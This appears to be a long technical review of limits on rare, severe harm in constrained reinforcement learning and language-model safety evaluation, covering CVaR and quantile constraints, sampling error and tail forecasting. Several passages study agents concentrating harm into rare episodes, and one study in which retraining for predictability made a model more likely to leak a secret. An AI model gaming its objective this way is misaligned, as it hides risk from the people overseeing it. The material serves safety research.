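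*Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar comparison with five seeds and also reports mean cost. Agents under quantile limits had a lower mean cost than agents under the expected-cost limit, whose mean was about 15. This is some evidence against a very large shift of harm into the tail, since moving from policy A to policy B in the first section raised mean harm almost sevenfold. But with a mean of 15, the worst tenth of episodes could still average 150, ten times the threshold. The comparison agents were also under a limit, so the experiment doesn't show what agents without one would have done.

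Tangri and Calliess do include agents without a limit, trained with PPO. They also trained agents using CPO with a 2% cap on the probability of crossing the line, and CVaR-CPO with a CVaR limit. CVaR-CPO uses a quantile critic, according to *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026). In the three tasks, a robot walks on a limited battery (EcoAnt), a robot drives to a goal past hazards (PointGoal), and an agent moves through a small grid with icy tiles (IcyLake). Each entry gives the violation rate and then the return, averaged over 30 seeds.

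| Task | No limit (PPO) | Quantile limit (CPO) | CVaR limit (CVaR-CPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 69.4%; 1,321 | 3.0%; 203 | 3.8%; 123 |
| PointGoal | 51.2%; 69.0 | 6.0%; 12.1 | 1.5%; 6.4 |
| IcyLake | 30.8%; 1.00 | 4.1%; 0.96 | 2.0%; 0.93 |

IcyLake comes closest to the missing test because the quantile limit reduces the return by only 4% there. The results don't include how many icy tiles the agents crossed in the remaining 4.1% of episodes, which would show whether the tail had shifted. PPO and CPO also update their policies differently. CPO and CVaR-CPO use mostly the same algorithm, so they would be a good way to compare the two kinds of limit if their episode costs were available.

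*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduced CPPO, which adds a CVaR limit to PPO, so comparing the two keeps the learner the same. On IcyLake, Tangri and Calliess found that both earned a return of 1.0, but CPPO crossed the line slightly more often (35% of episodes against 31%). They tried 12 settings without improvement and concluded that CPPO was behaving like PPO with no constraint. The limit evidently had little effect, so we can't tell from this result where an effective limit would move the harm.

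In their own experiments, Ying and colleagues set a minimum for the average return of the worst episodes, so "harm" here means poor performance. CPPO had a higher mean return than PPO on all five simulated robots, for example 3,145 against 2,726 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. It also performed better on some tasks when they changed the robot's mass or added noise to its sensors. The design suits the question because they trained the same learner with and without the constraint, but the main results are average returns. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) found that PPO with a CVaR limit had lower costs and better performance than PPO with an expected-cost limit. It calculated CVaR over the worst half of episodes and assumed a Gaussian distribution, so it provides little evidence about rare failures.

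Even without a tail statistic, the mean, standard deviation and violation rate together bound the average cost of violating episodes. If a share p of episodes cross the line, and their costs average x above the overall mean, they add at least px² to the variance, so x is at most σ/√p. For Canary, Tangri and Calliess's algorithm, the PointGoal line of 100 was typically five standard deviations above the mean, and about 1% of episodes crossed it. So x is at most 10σ, twice the distance from the mean to the line, and the violating episodes cost no more than about 200 on average. A moderate tail is unsurprising, because Canary limits the variance.

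### The worst tenth of episodes under expected-cost limits

Tetteh and Fleming measured severity directly by evaluating five standard algorithms on navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for constrained agents. Each algorithm had an expected-cost budget of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. In PointGoal1 and the harder PointGoal2, a robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards, and in PointButton1 it has to press the correct buttons. They then ran each final policy for 100 episodes with newly generated layouts and measured the tail as the mean cost of the worst ten episodes, which is CVaR at α = 10%.

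The last column follows from the mean and the tail.

| Algorithm | Task | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Tail | Tail ÷ budget | Mean of the other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 40 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 43 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 36 |
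| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 58 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 49 |

Tail costs are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. But most of these agents also broke the limit on expected cost, since only CPO had a mean cost below the limit of 25. Their tails are mainly evidence that training failed to enforce the limit. The evaluation also used the policy's average action in each state, whereas agents normally sample actions during training, so the tested behaviour was not exactly the behaviour that the limit applied to.

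CPO's result on PointGoal1 looks more like tail shifting. Its mean cost is 60% lower than SAC-Lagrangian's (19 against 48), but the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes is higher (139 against 116). In the other episodes, the average cost is about 6 for CPO and about 40 for SAC-Lagrangian, so CPO's harm is concentrated in fewer episodes.

However, both algorithms had the same limit, so comparing them doesn't show what would have happened without one. They also learn in different ways, and with three runs each, the gap of 23 between their tails could easily be chance. The strongest reason for doubt is that CPO's return was 2.9, compared with 25.4 for SAC-Lagrangian. An agent that moved harm into the tail to keep earning reward should have a high return.

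Other agents that barely did their task show the same pattern. SAC-Lagrangian's single run on PointGoal2 had a return of zero, a tail of 455 and a mean cost of 6 in the other episodes. On PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal, Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm had a return of −0.1, a mean cost of 20 and a tail of 204. They give the ratio of tail to mean as 10.2. The ratio cannot exceed 10 at α = 10%, so the excess presumably comes from rounding. A ratio this close to the maximum means that practically all the harm occurred in the worst tenth of episodes.

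These agents earned almost no reward, so it is hard to see what they could have gained from a worse tail. They may usually have stayed away from hazards and occasionally got stuck against one. That would fit the worst navigation episodes, where violations built up over long stretches.

### Tightening the limit

Tetteh and Fleming next tested whether stronger constraints could bring the tail within budget. They tried four kinds, in 38 training runs with one seed each:

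- Feasibility gating (13 runs) predicts whether the robot can still avoid a violation. In one version, the agent pursues reward where it can and reduces the predicted violation elsewhere.
- Budget as state (4 runs) adds the remaining budget to the policy's input. Once the agent has overspent, a penalty replaces the reward on every step.
- A tail-driven multiplier (12 runs) adjusts λ using the costs of the last ten training episodes, either through their CVaR or through their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
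- A CVaR critic (9 runs) predicts 32 quantiles of future cost and penalizes each action by the average of the highest ones.

On PointGoal1, all four failed in the same way. As the penalty grew, the return fell towards zero, but the tail stayed above about 130 and often rose. None of the 17 policies in the final comparison, including one with no constraint, brought the tail within the budget of 25. On PointButton1, the tail-driven multiplier and the CVaR critic produced tails of 200 to 420, again with a return near zero.

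Ignoring severity is unlikely to be the main cause of these failures, though a tail that rises as the limit tightens resembles tail shifting. The last two methods failed like the others even though they take severity into account. Premise 1 doesn't hold for them, so the agent could not have escaped the penalty by making its violations rarer and worse. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, in which case a strong penalty discourages the whole task.

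Budget as state is closer to a quantile limit, because once the budget runs out, the penalty per step doesn't depend on how much more harm the agent does. If agents exploit this, they should exceed the budget by unusually large amounts. The four runs of this method showed the same failure as the rest. That gives no sign that the fixed penalty made a difference, but four runs could easily miss such an effect.

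### Walking robots with a speed limit

Tetteh and Fleming got much better results on the four locomotion tasks with a speed threshold, where they again used OQ-SAC, the algorithm they had tested on PointPush1. OQ-SAC penalises predicted CVaR and favours promising but uncertain actions when exploring. Each entry in the table gives the return and then the tail.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
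|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868; 0 | 3,255; 597 | 3,146; 581 |
| Hopper | 877; 1.0 | 1,164; 97 | 517; 18 |
| Ant | 2,656; 0.9 | 2,909; 6.1 | 171; 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617; 10.7 | 1,273; 6.8 | 551; 54 |

OQ-SAC kept the tail within 25 on every seed for three of the tasks and on four of five seeds for Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, it reduced the tail from almost 600 to zero, with about a tenth less return.

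The CVaR penalty was not essential for keeping the tail small. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced it with a penalty on mean cost, the tail was still zero on HalfCheetah and only 0.5 on Hopper, and the Hopper agent's return was higher. Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian agents also had safe tails on both tasks when trained with a budget of 10 or 5 instead of 25, though with only one seed. In these runs, a tighter limit on expected cost went with a smaller tail, which is the opposite of tail shifting.

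Using CVaR did not guarantee a small tail either. WCSAC, which uses a Gaussian estimate of CVaR, had a tail of 180 on Hopper, compared with 97 for SAC-Lagrangian at a similar return. This is weak evidence against WCSAC, because results varied widely between seeds, and Tetteh and Fleming fixed its multiplier at 5, compared with 30 for OQ-SAC. Because they fixed both multipliers by hand, their experiments tested penalties rather than limits in the strict sense.

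### Safe episodes that also earn reward

Tetteh and Fleming propose that an agent can control its tail when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. They ran selected OQ-SAC policies for 200 episodes each. On HalfCheetah, every episode was within budget, and on Walker2d 99.5% were, with typical returns above 2,900. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were safe, though some of those earned a high return.

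They also found that one SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah had separate clusters of low-cost and high-cost episodes, somewhat like the gap in Basak and Shapiro's optimal plan. But 85 of its 200 episodes had costs above 250, so the high-cost cluster was far too common to be a tail that the limit didn't cover.

To vary the difficulty within one task, they changed the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and trained one OQ-SAC agent for each number.

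| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

More hazards generally meant a worse tail, although the two-hazard agent failed to learn the task and doesn't fit the trend.

Violation rates would give a misleading picture of these agents. Under a quantile limit with a threshold of 25 and α = 10%, the agents with one and two hazards would both pass. The one-hazard agent had ten violating episodes, with an average cost of 41. The two-hazard agent had six, with an average cost between 177 and 194. As the number of hazards rose from eight to sixteen, the violation rate fell from 66% to 37% while the tail cost more than doubled. These comparisons show that severity can rise while the violation rate falls, but they don't show what a limit does,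 because the environments differ.

Tetteh and Fleming present their account as an association. At least one method controlled the tail in every locomotion task, but none did in any navigation task, so any other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the result. Most results come from three seeds, and each tail estimate comes from ten episodes.

### CVaR limits at similar return

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* casts doubt on whether navigation itself is the obstacle. It introduces ORAC, the algorithm Tetteh and Fleming adapted to make OQ-SAC, and compares it with WCSAC and SAC-Lagrangian on ten seeds each. Episodes last 400 steps, and the cost budget is 10. In the table, the tail is the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes.

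| Algorithm and limit | PointGoal1: return, mean cost, tail | PointButton1: return, mean cost, tail |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian, expected cost | 35.1, 15.5, 31.0 | 14.6, 19.7, 36.1 |
| WCSAC, CVaR at α = 50% | 33.8, 5.0, 11.9 | 14.2, 6.7, 16.5 |
| ORAC, CVaR at α = 50% | 34.2, 4.9, 12.4 | 13.9, 5.4, 13.2 |
| WCSAC, CVaR at α = 25% | 32.1, 3.9, 10.6 | 10.1, 4.7, 11.4 |
| ORAC, CVaR at α = 25% | 32.8, 3.9, 10.0 | 11.2, 4.7, 12.7 |

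On PointGoal1, the CVaR-limited agents had 60% to 68% lower cost than SAC-Lagrangian in their worst quarter of episodes, and 3% to 9% lower return. This is the best available evidence that a CVaR limit can reduce tail cost without ruining performance. But part of the difference arises because SAC-Lagrangian exceeded its budget of 10, with a mean cost of 15.5.

The agents with α = 50% also provide a small test of whether a CVaR constraint shifts harm further into the tail. Their limit applies to the average cost of the worst half of episodes, so they could have met it by offsetting higher costs in the worst quarter with lower costs in the second-worst quarter. Instead, their cost in the worst quarter was well under half of SAC-Lagrangian's. The study has no results for rarer outcomes on these two tasks, such as the worst 1%.

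ORAC's results can be roughly compared with Tetteh and Fleming's because a budget of 10 for 400 steps is the same per step as 25 for 1,000. With non-negative costs, the worst tenth of episodes can average at most 2.5 times as much as the worst quarter. For ORAC with α = 25% on PointGoal1, that is at most 25, or 2.5 times the budget. The best of the five standard algorithms had a tail of 4.4 times the budget. However, ORAC trained for five million steps and Tetteh and Fleming's agents for only one million. The ORAC experiments also used a coarser simulation step, which speeds up training. Insufficient training may therefore explain some of the failures on navigation tasks.

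In CityLearn, a simulation of a building's energy use, meeting the CVaR limit required a much larger loss of reward. Cost measures departures from a comfortable temperature, reward penalizes demand on the power grid, and occasional power cuts are the rare events. At α = 5%, the tail cost fell from 861 for SAC-Lagrangian to about 700 for WCSAC and ORAC, within the limit of 720, but the reward penalty more than doubled. Mean cost fell by almost as much as the tail cost, so most of the improvement was not specific to the tail. During power cuts, the share of time outside the comfort range fell only from 73% to 70% for WCSAC and 65% for ORAC, while the share of unmet energy demand rose slightly.

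The same study includes a small maze where the trade-off is known exactly. A short path usually has a cost of 2, but the cost rises to 20 if a guard appears, which happens in 10% or 15% of episodes. A longer path always has a cost of 4 and earns less. The short path's mean cost is 3.8 or 4.7, depending on the guard's frequency, so it satisfies an expected-cost limit of 5, but its CVaR at α = 5% is 20, well above that limit.

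SAC-Lagrangian took the short path on every seed. An agent with no limit should do the same, because that path gives more reward, so the expected-cost limit neither improved the tail nor made it worse. ORAC learned the long path on all ten seeds with the more frequent guard and on eight with the rarer one. WCSAC learned it on six and three seeds, respectively, and some of its agents got stuck and took neither path.

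With a small change, this maze could provide the missing test of a quantile limit. Suppose the path with the highest reward always had a cost of 6, the next best had a cost of 20 in 4% of episodes and zero otherwise, and the long path still had a cost of 4 and the lowest reward. Without a limit, the agent should choose the first path. A quantile limit with a threshold of 5 and α = 5% would rule out that path but allow the next best, raising CVaR from 6 to 16. A CVaR limit of 5 would allow only the long path.

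## Rare harms that testing and training samples miss

The guard in that maze appears in at least one episode in ten, so an agent meets it many times during training. Policy C from the first section causes a harm of 15,000 in only one episode in 10,000. A CVaR limit would count that harm, but most samples of ordinary size don't contain it.

### How many episodes a test needs

If harm occurs with probability p in each independent episode, the probability that n episodes include no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. For policy C, a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of including no harm. In that case, the estimated CVaR is 0, while the true value at α = 5% is 30.

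In the other 10% of tests, the estimate is far too high, because one harmful episode among the worst 50 gives an average of 15,000/50 = 300. The estimates average 30 over many tests, but no single test of this size can give a figure near 30.

To have a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once, the evaluator needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p

or about 30,000 episodes for policy C. Seeing the event once still doesn't measure its frequency well. The relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10% takes a million episodes.

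By the same rule, if n episodes pass without harm, the evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only harm probabilities above 3/n. If no episode can cause more harm than H, CVaR is at most 3H/(nα). For H = 15,000 and α = 5%, 1,000 harmless episodes are compatible with a CVaR of 900, and it takes 36,000 to establish that CVaR is below 25. Establishing the same limit takes only 2,400 harmless episodes in locomotion tasks where an episode's cost cannot exceed 1,000. If harm has no maximum, no number of harmless episodes can establish a limit on CVaR.

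A quantile limit with α = 5% takes only about 60 clean episodes to check, however large the harm might be.

### The error in VaR and CVaR estimates

Market losses are easier to sample than policy C's harm, because every bad day gives some information about worse ones, but the estimates are still poor. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, resampled US stock returns from 1926 to 2014. With 300 days of data and α = 1%, the 99% confidence interval for VaR ran from 0.65 to 1.49 times the estimate. With 5,000 days, or 20 years, it still ran from 0.84 to 1.20.

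They also simulated returns from distributions whose true risk they knew. The tail index in the table describes how fast large losses become rarer as their size increases. With an index of 2.5, doubling the size of a large loss makes it about 2^2.5, or 5.7, times rarer. The other entries show the range that contained 99% of the estimates, as a multiple of the true value at α = 1%.

| Sample | Tail index | VaR estimate | CVaR estimate |
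|---|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 5 | 0.72–1.70 | 0.61–1.82 |
| 300 days | 2.5 | 0.61–2.46 | 0.42–3.42 |
| 4 years | 2.5 | 0.74–1.51 | 0.59–2.27 |
| 50 years | 2.5 | 0.91–1.11 | 0.84–1.31 |

CVaR is harder to estimate than VaR because it depends on the size of the largest losses. With 1,000 days of data and α = 1%, the VaR estimate is roughly the tenth-largest loss, so making the largest loss ten times worse doesn't change it. The CVaR estimate averages the ten largest losses, so it would rise. VaR ignores how large the losses beyond its threshold are, which makes it easier to estimate but also makes it a weak limit.

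Danielsson and Zhou prove that, for large samples, the relative variance of the CVaR estimate is 2(a − 1)/(a − 2) times that of the VaR estimate, where a is the tail index and must exceed 2. The average stock in their data has a tail index of 3.31, so estimating CVaR takes about 3.5 times as much data as estimating VaR with the same accuracy. The variance ratio is 1.4 for the Basel Committee's switch from VaR at α = 1% to expected shortfall at α = 2.5%.

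In the resampled stock returns with 300 days and α = 1%, however, CVaR seemed slightly more accurate than VaR. This is probably an artefact, since resampling can't produce a loss worse than those already in the 300 days.

They suggest that someone who needs CVaR might as well estimate VaR and multiply it by a constant. That is reasonable if losses have a smooth tail of known shape, but it would fail for policies B and C, whose VaR is zero.

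### Choosing the policy that looks safest

So far the evaluator has tested a single policy that someone else chose. The error becomes more dangerous when the evaluator uses the estimates to choose a policy.

Suppose a developer has eleven policies to choose from. One causes a harm of 30 in 3% of episodes, so its CVaR at α = 5% is 18. The other ten each cause a harm of 15,000 in 0.1% of episodes, so their CVaR is 300. The developer tests each policy for 1,000 episodes and keeps the one with the lowest estimated CVaR. Each of these ten has a 37% chance of causing no harm during testing, while the first policy almost certainly causes some. The chance that at least one of the ten causes no harm during testing is 99%, so the developer almost always picks one of the more dangerous policies.

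Each estimate in this example is right on average, but choosing the policy with the lowest estimate introduces bias, because a low estimate may reflect a lucky sample rather than a safe policy. Adding candidates makes a lucky sample more likely. Testing the chosen policy on 1,000 fresh episodes removes this selection bias but would still miss the harm 37% of the time.

*Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization* (Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn, 2009) measured this effect for an investor. The study simulated monthly returns on five assets, let the investor choose the portfolio with the lowest estimated CVaR, and compared that estimate with the portfolio's true CVaR. One simulated market had normally distributed returns. The other added a crash with exponentially distributed losses that hit all the assets in 5% of months. The table gives the ranges over 50 simulations, as percentages of the amount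 invested.

| Market | Months of data | Estimated CVaR | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 1.7–3.8 | 4.7–7.2 |
| Normal | 400 | 3.8–5.0 | 4.6–5.6 |
| With crashes | 50 | 1.9–47 | 22–111 |
| With crashes | 400 | 12–34 | 22–29 |

With 50 months of normal returns, even the highest estimate was below the lowest true value. Lim and colleagues also drew portfolios at random instead of optimizing them, and the estimates for those were only slightly too low. Most of the underestimation therefore came from the optimization.

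An investor who ignored the tail and minimized variance did better with 50 months of data. In the market with crashes, that investor's true CVaR was always between 23% and 24%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CVaR, because the simulated crash hit every asset and no portfolio could avoid it. In a third market, where crashes had a heavier tail and affected assets differently, the worst result from minimizing CVaR was lower than the worst from minimizing variance once the investor had at least 200 months of data. The journal version, *Conditional value-at-risk in portfolio optimization* (2011), describes CVaR as "coherent but fragile".

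### Arbitrage that exists only in the sample

With enough assets and few enough observations, the estimated risk can fall without limit. *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures* (Kondor and Varga-Haszonits, 2008) considers two portfolios, one of which happened to beat the other in every observed period. Buying the better one and selling the other short would have made money in every period, so a coherent measure gives this trade a negative risk. Adding more of the trade keeps lowering measured risk, so no portfolio has the lowest risk. The same is true of Armstrong and Brigo's ρ-arbitrage, but here the apparent profit may disappear in the next sample.

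For returns from a broad family that includes the normal distribution, the chance of such a pair of portfolios depends only on the numbers of assets and observations. With 10 assets, the formula gives 32% for 20 months of data and about one in 7,000 for 40 months. For large portfolios, the chance drops abruptly at two observations per asset. Fitting a normal distribution to the data doesn't fully solve the problem. Varga-Haszonits and Kondor (2008), in *The instability of downside risk measures*, found that even when returns are normal, some samples still have no optimal portfolio under VaR as well as expected shortfall.

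Limits on position size keep positions from growing without bound, but they don't remove the error. The optimizer still puts as much as the limits allow into whichever assets did best in the sample. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits consider this worse in one respect, because nobody notices the error. It is similarly easy to miss in an agent whose harm can't be negative, because the agent's estimated CVaR stops falling at zero, which looks like an excellent result.

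### A sampled CVaR limit can shift the tail

Selecting policies by their estimated risk can bring back the problem that CVaR was meant to solve. Policy A, which causes a harm of 30 in 10% of episodes, and policy C should both fail a CVaR limit of 25. In a test of 1,000 episodes, A fails almost every time, but C passes 90% of the time and would pass just as often if its harm were 15 million.

A CVaR limit checked on n episodes therefore behaves like a quantile limit when the harm is much rarer than one in n. The severity of the harm doesn't affect whether the policy passes, so premise 1 holds again. If A earns the highest reward and C the next highest, a developer with no limit would choose A, and one with a sampled CVaR limit would usually choose C.

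Training involves many more episodes than a typical test, but the policy keeps changing, and each update may use very few episodes. Tetteh and Fleming adjusted one multiplier using the last ten. Policy C's harm would be absent from a ten-episode window 99.9% of the time, and if the harm did raise the multiplier, the multiplier would usually fall again before the next occurrence.

### Learning from the worst episodes alone

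CVaR training also wastes most of its data. At α = 5%, the gradient gives no weight to 95% of episodes. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) show in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that this can slow learning and also keep the agent from learning behaviour it needs, because the discarded episodes may include that behaviour.

Their test is a maze with a short path and a long one. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step deducts one point, up to a total of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path takes an average of 32 points. The short path has the higher average return, but the long one has the better CVaR at α = 5%. During training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch. None of these episodes was among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned from them.

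Most of the worst episodes reached neither the guard nor the target, and all of those had the same return of −32. When more than a share α of episodes tie for the worst return, a small change to the policy doesn't alter CVaR, and the gradient is zero. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". They prove that if a share β of episodes are tied, with β greater than α, the chance of escaping within m updates of N episodes each is at most

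m · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With 400 episodes per update, α = 5% and β = 25%, the chance of escape within a million updates is less than one in ten million. Larger batches lower this bound further.

This agent was maximizing the CVaR of its return. An agent with a separate reward and a CVaR limit on harm still learns about reward from every episode, so the problem should be less severe. But if more than 5% of its episodes reach the maximum possible cost, the CVaR gradient is also zero, so raising λ has no effect on the update.

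### Sampling dangerous conditions more often

An evaluator who knows which conditions lead to harm can create them more often in tests and then correct for the higher frequency. This method, called importance sampling, weights each episode by its real probability divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose policy C causes harm only in storms, which occur in 0.1% of episodes. One storm in ten leads to harm. The evaluator makes half of 1,000 test episodes stormy. About 50 episodes will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated probability of harm is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.01%. The standard error is about 14% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need around half a million episodes to match that precision.

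Greenberg and colleagues apply this to training, with a sampler that learns which conditions give low returns and selects them more often. They combine it with a gradual start, in which the agent first learns from all episodes and α falls to its target over the first 80% of training. In the maze, only the combination worked. The agent failed to learn the long path with the sampler alone, and still favored the short one with the gradual start alone. In a driving game where the car ahead occasionally braked hard, the combined method lowered the CVaR cost at α = 1% by 28%.

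The method works only if developers can control the training conditions and describe them well. If harm also has a cause that nobody thought to vary, over-sampling storms leaves fewer episodes in other weather that might reveal it. Different conditions may also become dangerous as the agent learns, so Greenberg and colleagues draw 20% of each batch from the original conditions.

With language models, the rare event is often an unusual reply to an ordinary query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, samples replies from that version, and reweights them by how likely the original model was to produce them. With 500 samples, this method can estimate the probability of harmful replies that occur about once in 10,000 samples, while 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful replies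 95% of the time.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers much rarer events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. At that probability, the 3/p rule requires three billion samples. Importance sampling also carries a risk that the statistics don't measure. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during a test.

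### Extrapolating beyond the worst observation

The alternative is to infer unseen harm from the worst harm seen so far. Extreme-value theory justifies this under certain conditions. Above a high threshold u, the excess harm of many distributions approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(C − u > y | C > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excess and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and if ξ is negative, harm has a maximum. The evaluator fits both numbers to the observed excesses and uses the formula for larger excesses. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this theorem to train agents.

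The theorem applies to independent observations from one fixed distribution, and episodes from a changing policy do not meet that condition. The threshold also has to be high enough for the approximation to hold and low enough to leave sufficient data above it. Finally, whatever causes the worst harm must already have produced milder harm in the sample. If a test of policy C finds no harm, all 1,000 observations are zero and there is no tail data to fit.

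Small errors in ξ can greatly change the mean excess, which is σ/(1 − ξ). Raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes it five times as large, and at ξ = 1 it becomes infinite. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) scored the toxicity of replies from four small language models and found three ways that estimates of ξ can go wrong.

With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and a standard goodness-of-fit test detected no problem. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ takes at least 1,570 observations above the threshold for each model, or about 31,400 prompts if 5% exceed it.

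The toxicity scores also could not exceed 1, and very toxic replies clustered just below that maximum. The fits gave ξ between 0.9 and 1.2, and the highest value implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a bounded score. After a transformation that removed the maximum, ξ was between −0.18 and 0. A maximum on an agent's episode cost could cause the same error.

Finally, two models seemed to differ at one of the five thresholds tried, but not at nearby ones. This evidence comes from one set of prompts, and Zhou doesn't conclude that the method is unsuitable for language models in general.

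### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models especially need to extrapolate from test results, because a model tested on thousands of queries may go on to answer billions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that even OpenAI's simulation of deployment, which estimates how common a behaviour will be, loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

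Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that each query produces the harmful behaviour, which can be above zero even if the behaviour never appears in the test. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. If the tail has the assumed form, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a given value falls in a straight line as that value rises. They extend the line to estimate the highest score to expect among many more queries.

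Each tenfold increase in queries then shrinks the riskiest query's −log p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces the behaviour with probability p = 10⁻⁶, and the factor is 0.7. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4.2 at 1,000 queries, 2.9 at 10,000 and 2.1 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour almost 1% of the time.

Researchers tested forecasts of how often a specified behaviour occurs, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the result for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Such forecasts could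 supply the probability in a CVaR calculation, but not the size of the harm.

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source and extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, to predict how likely a reply was to begin with an offensive word. Their forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

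They trace such errors to several causes. Sampling noise affects every model and tends to make the forecast slightly too high. A tail that isn't straight can make it too high or too low. The most worrying cause is a rare kind of query that is missing from the test, which makes the forecast too low. If one prompt in a hundred million is of a dangerous kind, a test of a million will probably contain none, and a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The scores on ordinary prompts may carry no information about the dangerous kind, in which case no method of extrapolation can help.

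Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrain the model to make its tail easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, the retraining cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the error by a factor of 3.2.

Training on forecast error alone can backfire, because a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In the password game, removing the safeguard against this lowered the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. Even with the safeguard, training needs examples of the rare prompts, and the retrained models were tested only on kinds of prompts included in training.

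## Language models and harms that the cost signal leaves out

More test episodes help only if the cost signal is high for the harmful ones, and in Safety Gym it isn't high for episodes with broken vases. The problem is harder to notice in language models because their cost signal usually comes from another neural network, trained on people's judgements of sample replies.

### Training a language model under a harm limit

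For a language model, an episode is usually one reply to one prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model is then trained so that its replies score higher on the reward model, with a penalty for diverging from the original language model.

Safe RLHF, which Dai and co-authors introduced in 2023, adds a limit on harm. Annotators also judge which of two replies is more harmful, and a second network, the cost model, learns from those judgements. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, write the training problem as

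maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

where x is the prompt, y the reply, r the reward, c the cost and τ the cap. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the trained model π differs from the starting model π₀, and β is the weight of that penalty.

The cap on average cost was a compromise, because the stricter goal of keeping the cost of every possible reply below zero is hard to achieve with neural networks (*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, 2025). Harmless replies can have negative costs in this setup, and Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) object in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* that good replies can then offset bad ones. If 98% of replies have a cost of −1 and the rest have a cost of 40, the mean is −0.18, which meets a cap of zero.

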